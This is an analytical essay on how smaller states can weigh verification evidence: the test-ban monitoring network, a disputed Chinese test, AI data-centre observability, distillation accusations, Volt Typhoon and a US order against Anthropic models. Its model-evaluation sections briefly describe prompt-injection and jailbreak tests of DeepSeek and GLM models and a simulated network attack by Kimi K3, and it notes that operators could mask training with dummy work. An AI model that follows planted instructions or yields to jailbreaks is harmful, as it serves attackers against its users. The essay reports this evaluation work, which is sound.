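Under Article IV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), the secretariat must give all parties the data, "both raw and processed", and equal and timely access to everything in storage. On request it must also hand over its data-processing methods, so that a sceptical government can redo the analysis. The organisation pays for its standard reports, and members pay only for extras.

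The network uses four kinds of sensor, which CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts the certified stations, meaning those that have passed its technical checks. The last column, from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), shows the share of expected data from certified stations that was available.

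| Sensor | What it records | Stations planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data available, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Seismic, auxiliary | The same | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles; at 40 stations also gases such as xenon | 80 | 73 | 96% for particles, 87% for gases |

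Sixteen laboratories support the radionuclide stations. The complete system will have 337 facilities in 89 countries.

Each host state owns and operates its own stations, so Chinese operators handle the data from China's stations. To guard against tampering, the CTBTO digitally signs each station's data and fits the equipment boxes with devices that reveal interference.

The data travel in near real time to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there looks for signals at different stations that could have come from a single event, and estimates its time, place and size. Analysts then review the results and publish a bulletin. The centre leaves member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. At the IAEA, by contrast, the Director General gives the Board an assessment of the evidence.

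A government normally receives the data through a national data centre, which may be a small team with a few computers. The CTBTO supplies the software free and trains the staff. Even so, for years many signatories could not use their right to the data. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states to set up or revive a national centre, most recently Somalia and Latvia, and has given equipment to 19. In 2025 it installed systems in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, the Solomon Islands and Yemen. A foreign ministry still needs a seismologist it trusts to interpret the recordings.

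The budget for 2025 was $139 million, and the total since 1997 is about $3.1 billion. Under the treaty, members share the cost on the United Nations scale, where the poorest countries pay 0.001%, or roughly $1,400 a year each. The system still depends on larger contributors paying on time, and the EU has asked the secretariat for possible contingency plans in case dues remain unpaid.

### How states without bombs came to do the monitoring

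In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and an inspector might also be a spy. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that summer left underground tests legal.

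In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, at Sweden's suggestion, set up a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic data. In the group's first large trial, in 1984, some three dozen countries exchanged basic readings such as the arrival times of waves. In a second trial, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. A third began in 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington, and the present network grew out of it. The scientists had worked on the system for almost twenty years before diplomats settled the treaty.

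In the mid-1980s the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania also pressed Washington and Moscow to suspend testing, and offered to check the halt themselves. At a summit in Mexico in August 1986 they proposed sending their own experts to monitoring stations at the American and Soviet test sites. The Soviet Union, which had already stopped testing, welcomed the idea, but the Reagan administration wanted to continue testing and declined. None of the six had declared nuclear weapons, although India had exploded what it called a peaceful device in 1974. They offered neutrality more than better equipment, and they would still have needed both powers' consent to get near the test sites.

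### The argument over national technical means

When formal negotiations began in 1994, a shared network was less controversial than the other evidence states might bring. The United States wanted to be able to use its own satellites and sensors (its "national technical means") to justify an inspection. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, the United States argued that a cheat could calculate what the shared network would miss and design an explosion to avoid detection, but could not do this with sensors whose capabilities were secret.

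China and Pakistan led the opposition, objecting that most members would never see such information and that a treaty that accepted it would legitimise spying, at which Western countries were better. Pakistan's foreign minister, Sardar Aseff Ahmad Ali, cited his country's experience of "undue harassment" and said such evidence could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, contrasted it with the "relatively objective and just" international network. China and Pakistan wanted the network to have its own satellites, but most delegations would not pay for them.

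Other non-aligned states mainly wanted to limit abuse. Several could accept national evidence if the network's data corroborated it. The negotiators considered several ways to do this:

- Iran would have based inspection requests on network data alone, with other information as a supplement.
- France would have admitted both kinds of evidence and given them different weight.
- South Africa wanted the treaty organisation to evaluate the national evidence.
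- Australia would have let an inspection based on network data go ahead unless two thirds of the members voted to stop it, but required two thirds in favour if the only evidence was national.

The Australian scheme required more members to agree when they were less able to check the evidence. The United States rejected attempts at compromise and called the matter a "treaty breaker". American officials had indicated that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to tell the Senate that the ban was verifiable if the United States compromised.

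Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, wrote a compromise on national evidence that China eventually accepted. A state may base its request for an inspection on the network's data, on "relevant technical information" from its own means, or on both. It must have obtained its own information in line with generally recognised principles of international law, which Russia understood to exclude espionage. Ramaker also stressed the treaty's safeguards against abuse, including a rule that verification must rest on objective information. An inspection needs the same number of votes whatever the evidence, but China and others were reassured by the expectation that members would find the network's data more persuasive.

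China then turned to the voting rule for inspections. The United States had first wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority voted to stop them. Ramaker proposed requiring approval from a majority of the 51-seat Executive Council, which the United States could accept. China wanted a higher threshold and said it could not sign without one. In August 1996 the two countries agreed on 30 votes. India, which wanted a commitment to nuclear disarmament, still blocked the treaty in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September.

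Under the 30-vote rule, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, whereas the IAEA leaves abstentions out when it calculates a majority. A request fails if 22 of the 51 members withhold their support. North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe hold 17 seats between them, so even with all of those votes an accuser would need 13 more from the other four regions. The 30 votes required are 59% of the membership. The IAEA's June and November 2025 votes on Iran passed with 19 of 35 members in favour, or 54%, and would have failed by this standard.

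The Council could act on a request only after the treaty enters into force, and would then have 96 hours to decide. The accused state would have up to 72 hours to explain itself, and the secretariat would pass on any further data it had. The accusing and accused states could join the discussion but not vote. An approved team would have to arrive within six days of the request.

### North Korea, October 2006

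North Korea said on 3 October 2006 that it would test a nuclear weapon, and on 9 October that it had done so. It had not signed the treaty, and the network was only about three fifths complete, but more than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded the explosion. Signatories had a first automatic estimate of its time, location and size within about two hours. Most outside estimates put the energy released below the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, although North Korea had reportedly told China to expect 4,000.

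The recordings showed an explosion, not an earthquake, but they could not show that it was nuclear. Several hundred tonnes of conventional explosive would have shaken the ground in much the same way, and some analysts wondered whether North Korea was bluffing. About two weeks later, a radionuclide station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of xenon-133, a radioactive gas. Weather models showed that the gas could have drifted from the test site.

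The Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions on 14 October, two days before American officials announced that their own air samples contained radioactive debris. Its resolution condemned the test but expressed concern at North Korea's "claim" to have conducted it.

On the first day, a small state could therefore conclude from shared data that a large explosion had taken place where North Korea said, and that it was smaller than expected. By the end of the month, it could conclude without relying on the Americans that the device was very probably nuclear. This was an easy case, because North Korea had announced the test and nobody needed persuading. The network might also have found no xenon, as happened after North Korea's second test in 2009.

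### Lop Nur, June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that he also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and of hiding explosions by "decoupling", setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China.

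The same day, the CTBTO (2026) published a reply by its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, who said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 GMT and its magnitude as 2.75. PS23, a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the shared network, recorded the signal, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

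In his second statement, also from the CTBTO (2026), Floyd said that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far smaller, so analysts could not determine their cause from the data alone. The two statements are consistent, because the network can record an event that is too small for analysts to identify.

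NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Explosions produce this pattern, but earthquakes can too, and the two are especially hard to tell apart with data from a single good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. NORSAR seismologist Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that there was no strong conclusive evidence.

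One station is a problem for location as well. Seismologists can work out the distance to an event from the delay t between the two types of wave, which travel at different speeds:

distance = t / (1 / shear speed − 1 / compressional speed)

At typical wave speeds of 4.5 and 8 km per second, a 60-second delay means the event was about 620 km away. Several stations can locate an event at the point where their distances agree, but a single station must also rely on a rough estimate of direction. The coordinates in Floyd's statement put the two events nearly 60 km apart, which may partly reflect that imprecision.

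A state with a competent seismologist could also check whether the American accusation was physically possible. A common rule for explosions in hard rock is that magnitude equals 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes), so a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. The US National Academies of Sciences estimated in 2012 that decoupling, or muffling, a test in rock might reduce its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The signal would therefore fit a muffled test of roughly 110 to 220 tonnes, but also a much smaller explosion in solid rock or a minor earthquake. The rule comes from larger explosions and is unreliable at this size, but it is enough to show that the accusation is possible and that the signal doesn't prove it.

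Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, compared waveforms to search that day's recordings for small events. He set out three possibilities: a test was below the network's detection threshold, the data centre missed it, or there was no test.

The American analysis, the CTBTO's detection and NORSAR's study all appear to rely on much the same recording, so a small state should not count them as three separate pieces of evidence. Suppose it initially thinks it 10% likely that China tested that day, or odds of 1 to 9, and considers such a signal twice as likely if China tested as if it didn't. The signal raises its estimate to 18%. Counting the three analyses separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would wrongly raise it to 47%, or odds of 8 to 9. The second and third analyses make it more certain what the signal looks like, but they don't add another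 signal. Anyone could find out which station was involved, whereas in the Iraq case outsiders could not see that several reports had one source.

The state could go further only by trusting Washington's other evidence, such as satellite pictures or intercepts. Some trust might be reasonable, and commercial images have shown new drilling at the Lop Nur test site. But the state doesn't have to vote on the accusation, and it can't ask for an inspection because neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty. An inspection now would be too late to find short-lived gases, although drilling might still reach longer-lived debris.

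Still, the dispute is narrower than the earlier ones. Nobody questions whether the recording is genuine, and more than five years later all members could still examine the stored data. If Beijing accused Washington of a small test in Nevada, a dependent state could apply the same method.

### What outsiders can see of a data centre

China could not stop the shock waves of an underground explosion from reaching Kazakhstan. Training an AI model sends out no comparable signal. The site gives off mostly waste heat, and outsiders can see only the building, its cooling equipment and its power supply.

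Analysts can count and measure the cooling units on a satellite image to estimate how much heat the site was built to remove, which is close to the power it can use. Where governments publish building permits and power contracts, analysts can check the estimate against them. If a site can draw 100 megawatts and each AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site has room for about 50,000 chips. If each chip needs between 1.5 and 2.5 kilowatts, the number is between 40,000 and 67,000. This gives only an upper limit on how much computing the site could do in a month, since the building may be half empty or its chips may be busy answering customers.

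A small state can repeat this work with commercial satellite images, although the United States and China have sharper ones. EU members share their own satellite centre. Finding the sites is harder. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes the best-known open datasets, estimated in 2025 that its list of AI supercomputers covered 10–20% of the world's total capacity. About three quarters of the listed capacity was in the United States and about 15% in China. Epoch estimated that its separate dataset of the largest data centres, which draws on satellite images and permits, covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered by November 2025.

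A government can therefore learn very little from a missing entry. Suppose it puts the chance of a hidden project at 20%. If a dataset would list such a project 15% of the time, finding nothing there multiplies the odds by 0.85, and the estimate falls only to about 17.5%. In practice it should fall less, because a state hiding a project will choose a site that is hard to spot. With the test-ban network, a government can rule out an ordinary explosion above a known size almost anywhere, but no public dataset yet lets it rule out a large training run above a known size.

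Power use could reveal more than satellite images. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's electricity demand rises and falls in a regular pattern. Demand is less regular when the chips are serving many customers at once. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) cites early research suggesting that such patterns can help to distinguish training from other computing. But satellites cannot measure a building's demand second by second. Doing so requires a meter at the site or data from the grid operator, and therefore the host government's consent. The site's operator can also smooth the pattern with dummy work or batteries, as some already do to protect the grid.

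Even a perfect meter could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could show that a long training run took place, so it would suit a cap on computing power better than a conditional halt. Drafters of AI treaties have again turned to national technical means.

Equal access to raw data would also be harder to arrange for AI. A seismic recording is nearly harmless, so the signatories lose little by sharing it with 187 governments. Daley argues that in AI, each additional measure of assurance may expose something strategically valuable. A detailed log of a training run could reveal a company's methods. The raw results of a biological-weapons evaluation might include the dangerous instructions themselves, which it would not be sensible to send to every member of a treaty. Dependent states would then have to rely on summaries, unless a body they all trusted could examine the originals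 for them.

States that host foreign companies' data centres are perhaps the nearest equivalent to Kazakhstan. They can require meters on their own territory and share the readings with others, and Daley notes that any real system would need their cooperation. The Lowy Institute makes a case for Australia, which has 160 data centres, no frontier developer to protect and 21 test-ban facilities, the third-largest number of any state. But it concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. Australia could still run trials in working data centres and publish the readings, as the seismologists did in 1984 without a treaty requiring it.

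## Rival accusations by Washington and Beijing: copied AI models and the Volt Typhoon hacks

The United States and China have each asked other governments to accept their reading of evidence that starts out in the logs of private firms. On 24 April 2026, the US State Department told its embassies to warn their host governments that Chinese companies were copying American AI models. Two years earlier, Chinese agencies had announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Washington called Chinese, was an American invention. Every member of the nuclear test-ban treaty can ask for the recording of a suspicious tremor, but no similar arrangement exists for evidence of a copied AI model or a break-in at a power company.

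### What distillation is

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formally introduced it in 2015 as a way to make a small "student" model imitate a large "teacher" that costs more to run. An outsider who wants to copy a commercial model sees only the text that the paid service returns. The outsider sends the service many questions and trains its own model on the questions and answers. It can also ask the teacher to write out its reasoning, or to grade the student's answers, and then train the student to earn higher grades.

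Developers commonly distil their own models, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls the method legitimate and widely used. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models against its terms, through accounts that hide the user's identity.

### The cable and the evidence behind it

Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) carries a report by Reuters, which saw the department's cable. The department told diplomats to raise the alleged theft with their foreign counterparts and "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up" by Washington. The cable named three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The department sent it the day after the White House made similar accusations in a memorandum, on the day DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, and a few weeks before President Trump was due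 in Beijing.

The public evidence came mostly from three companies. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, summarises what they disclosed in February:

- Anthropic said that the three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.
- OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and get round its access restrictions.
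- Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

Each company read the logs of its own service, so these are separate observations. But all three compete with the accused firms, and Anthropic used its announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Their later reports are less independent, because by early April the three had begun sharing information about distillation.

The size of the campaigns varied much more than the cable's wording suggested. Of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and a little over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best-known name on the list. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model gained from them, which Just Security concedes is hard to measure from outside.

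The companies did not publish the account records, payment details or most of the questions. They had some reason to withhold them, since publishing a detection method would help the next copier avoid it. But foreign ministries could not check the evidence, just as they could not check secret intelligence.

In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six firms, now including Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. They listed the American models each firm had allegedly copied and the skills it was after, but cited no accounts or logs when naming the firms.

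Readers can still check part of this against public release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. Both came out after the stated period, and long after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. DeepSeek kept issuing updates under the V3 name, so the agencies may have meant a later version and been careless about the dates. This is a much smaller fault than a false signature on a uranium contract, but it is a reason to give less weight to the rest of the list, which outsiders can't check.

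Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to learn from it.

### China's answer

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry". DeepSeek had said earlier that it trained V3 on ordinary web pages and had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. It could still have unintentionally included some of the many ChatGPT answers that people have posted online.

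Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives the fuller Chinese case, and it doesn't really dispute that copying took place. It argues that distillation is normal, citing Alpaca and Vicuna, two American university models trained on material from OpenAI's GPT models, and that it cannot produce the engineering advances in Chinese models. It also complains of a double standard, because Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors after downloading pirated copies of their books. The double standard bears on whether Washington is entitled to complain, but it is little help to a government trying to judge whether the accusation is true.

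The essay's best example shows how outsiders can sometimes trace a model's origin without secret logs. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Developers noticed the label "kimi-k2p5-rl" in its responses, and a co-founder admitted that his team had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had released that model openly, so this was not covert distillation.

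### Which claims a state can test

The cable mixed claims about how the models were made with claims about how they behave, and a dependent state is in a very different position to judge each.

| Claim in the cable | What would settle it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms secretly used American models to train their own | Account, payment and traffic logs | The American companies and agencies; in part, a state that hosts a reseller or proxy service |
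| The copies match the originals only on selected tests | New tests on the released model | Any state with a few engineers and suitable chips |
| The campaigns deliberately strip out security protections | Attempts to misuse or hijack the model | The same states, for weak protections; only the developer knows whether it removed them on purpose |
| The copies are no longer politically neutral | The same questions in several languages | Almost any state, once it decides what counts as neutral |

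The last three claims can be tested because the main Chinese developers release their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Japanese reporting summarised in UDN's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*, the equipment to run Moonshot's very large Kimi K3 costs between several million and several tens of millions of yen, or at most a few hundred thousand dollars. Most governments could afford that.

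States may be able to test the first claim without seeing the logs. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A company could include some distinctive false answers and deposit a sealed list of them with a neutral body. If a Chinese model later gave the same false answers, any state could confirm it by asking the model those questions. But researchers in dependent states often reach American models through the same resellers, and could receive altered answers without knowing it.

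### The American tests of Chinese models

The testable claims rest largely on work by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published its first results on Chinese models on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Testers also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working with. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models.

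CAISI's later evaluations filled in the picture:

| Published | Model | Ability | Safeguards and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Modest gain on DeepSeek V3.1; below GPT-5 on software and cyber tasks | Repeated about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, very few in Spanish or Arabic |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the American frontier | Not covered |
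| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | 31 public hijacking attacks all failed; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |
| July 2026, with Britain's AI Security Institute | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 32.2% on cyber tasks, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models | Not covered |

The V4 evaluation is the best support for the cable's second claim. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its tests in advance, including some unpublished tasks, and found V4 closer to models eight months old. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On public mathematics contests, V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5. This gap could mean that V4 learned to imitate answers, but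 it could also mean that DeepSeek reported its best results, as most developers do.

The claim about stripped protections has less support. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, whose maker the September advisory accuses of copying, and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused to build working exploits in ten trials, so its protections are patchy. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards, wherever the model came from.

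The bias results matter more to some governments than to others. CAISI's figures show that a ministry working in Spanish or Arabic would have met almost none of the talking points that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated in Chinese. But CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models. Two private American tests also suggest that DeepSeek's models are biased. The security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 sensitive questions to DeepSeek, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the model followed party restrictions even in its open version. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that DeepSeek-V3 leaned towards escalation when asked for foreign-policy advice.

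### How far to trust the tester

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the first evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to nearly every government that received the cable. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. He is right that weak safeguards differ from features built to harm the user, and a minister who heard only Lutnick's summary could easily have confused the two.

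The results were also less one-sided than the summary. In CAISI's tables, DeepSeek V3.1 beat Opus 4, then a leading Anthropic model, on three of eight benchmarks, one in science and two in mathematics.

CAISI has nonetheless published results unwelcome to its own government, and Goldman's novice can use such admissions against interest. In 2025 it reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but by May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, many of the 2025 tests were public, so any laboratory could rerun them, although CAISI wrote its own test for censorship.

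Britain joined the Kimi K3 test as a second team but did not run a separate experiment. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a 32-step attack on a mock company network, which K3 completed in one of ten attempts. Moonshot has since released the weights, so others can repeat the attack, but they can't repeat the comparison with American models because the evaluators didn't name those models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

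The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that the model's weak cyber result supports the charge of distillation, but the support is slight. Suppose the result were 60% likely if Moonshot had copied Claude and 50% likely if it had simply had fewer chips. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise a government's confidence in the charge from 50% to about 55%.

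Tests outside the two governments gave mixed results. A ranking by a Nikkei subsidiary and the American firm Weights & Biases placed Kimi K3 sixth overall, ahead of Google's models, but 70th at filtering out inappropriate content. In November an Israeli security firm planted flaws in web applications it had built. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm tested no Anthropic models, and finding a flaw in a small web application is easier than the browser exploits and network attacks in the government tests. Still, a state that relied only on CAISI would have underestimated Chinese models for this kind of work.

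### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a state-sponsored group based in China, which it called Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure, including communications networks on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published a joint technical advisory the same day. A second advisory, in February 2024, reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems and had kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years. American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war.

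The hackers entered through devices exposed to the internet, such as firewalls, and used stolen passwords and the victims' own administrative software, which left little malware to find. They hid their traffic by passing it through old home and office routers they had taken over. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the hackers' software from hundreds of routers in the United States.

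The advisories listed the commands the intruders typed and the signs network operators should look for, so any state could search its own systems. The public evidence that the intruders worked for Beijing was weaker. It consisted mainly of their resemblance to earlier groups and their choice of targets, which had little value for ordinary spying or for profit. The governments withheld the names of most victims and any intelligence they had on the people involved.

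China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center answered with three reports in 2024, written with a state laboratory and the security company 360. The first, in April, noted that some internet addresses linked to Volt Typhoon also appeared in a security firm's study of Dark Power, a ransomware gang. It concluded that the hackers were criminals, and that American agencies and Microsoft had invented a Chinese state link to win budgets, contracts and the renewal of a surveillance law. Congress was debating that law at the time and renewed it days later. The July report expanded on these motives. The October report discussed Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks had exposed in 2017. Marble disguises the text inside malware, and its test files included samples in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. The report also said that more than 50 foreign experts, whom it did not name, had written in to agree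 that the American evidence was inadequate.

The reports explain the intrusions badly, although American agencies do have the motives and tools described, which gave a sceptical government reason to consider the argument. Hackers of all kinds rent or hijack the same servers, so a shared address is weak evidence that two intrusions were the work of the same group. Ransomware gangs announce themselves and demand money, whereas these intruders stayed quiet for years. Chinese text planted in malware would matter little, because the campaign used hardly any malware.

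Outside researchers largely sided with Washington. Three American security firms, Secureworks, Lumen and Dragos, each described Volt Typhoon using data from their own clients or networks. Dragos found the group inside a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts, where it had been for over 300 days. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne, another American firm, argued in early 2024 that Chinese accusations against the United States generally recycled leaked documents and lacked technical proof. Beijing has since offered more technical evidence. In October 2025 it accused the National Security Agency of breaking into China's national time service and published a technical account that listed 42 hacking tools.

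The closest China is reported to have come to admitting the infrastructure hacks was at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. According to The Wall Street Journal in April 2025, Chinese officials there linked the hacks to American support for Taiwan, which the American delegation took as a tacit admission. China has never confirmed this in public, so other governments again have only a second-hand account, based on how the Americans understood an indirect remark.

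### How third states responded

The states that backed the Volt Typhoon accusation were America's closest intelligence partners, so the five signatures are much weaker evidence than five separate findings would be. But the partners gave their own views of the danger. Canada judged the direct threat to its infrastructure to be lower than the threat to America's. Australia and New Zealand said only that theirs could be vulnerable. In June 2024 Japan's computer emergency team warned of a long-running campaign that used the same methods against Japanese organisations.

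In 2025, thirteen countries accused Chinese companies over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telephone networks that was separate from Volt Typhoon. The Dutch intelligence services stated that they could confirm part of the American findings from their own intelligence. That confirmation is far more useful to a state that relies on others' intelligence than another country's signature on the accusation.

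Few if any foreign governments officially endorsed the Chinese account. Most said nothing about either version, and staying silent had little consequence because nobody was asking them to vote.

Many Western and some Asian governments had barred officials from using DeepSeek before the cable, citing privacy rather than copying. Some had their own evidence. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025, found that it had sent users' prompts to a company in Beijing without their consent, and let downloads resume after changes. Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems on the advice of its security agencies, whose reasoning the public could not examine.

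At least two governments were not simply taking sides, since they restricted both American and Chinese chatbots. Italy's privacy authority, which blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over similar concerns. India's finance ministry told its staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices. In the same week, India's technology minister announced a plan to host DeepSeek on Indian servers, which would keep the data in India while allowing people to use the cheap model.

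Price and convenience probably influenced who used the Chinese models more than either accusation did. DeepSeek remained among the most used open models throughout the dispute. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 as a base for its Southeast Asian language model, a year before American agencies accused Alibaba of copying. Switching would cost a government in that position money, and it would gain nothing itself from protecting Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue.

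Singapore was also unusually frank about hacking. In July 2025 it announced that UNC3886, a group Western researchers link to China, was attacking its critical infrastructure. It had found the intruders itself and didn't need American evidence. Its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, still declined to name a country, saying it was not in Singapore's interest to do so then. This would be partisan if he would have named the United States in a similar case, but Singapore has not publicly faced one.

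## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and who could test the models

On 12 June 2026, seven weeks after the US government's cable about Chinese copying of American AI models, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American developer Anthropic. It withdrew the order 18 days later. The order restricted the use of finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones, so it was not a conditional halt. But officials had decided, on evidence they did not publish, that an AI system was too dangerous as it stood. A halt agreement would ask dependent states to vote on judgements of this kind.

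### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block help with hacking and sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use the model to find and fix software weaknesses. Anthropic had announced the first version, Mythos Preview, in April and called it too risky to distribute widely.

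On 2 June, a week before the launch, the White House issued an executive order that invited developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before other partners received them. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, officials will use a classified threshold to decide which models count. Other governments therefore cannot tell whether a given model has crossed it.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

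Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls this way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was unusual. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about supplying the military intelligence services of specific countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to people of every nationality. The Commerce Department had also held, in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

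The order also affected American users, including the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the April preview. It was unclear how Anthropic decided which partners could keep it.

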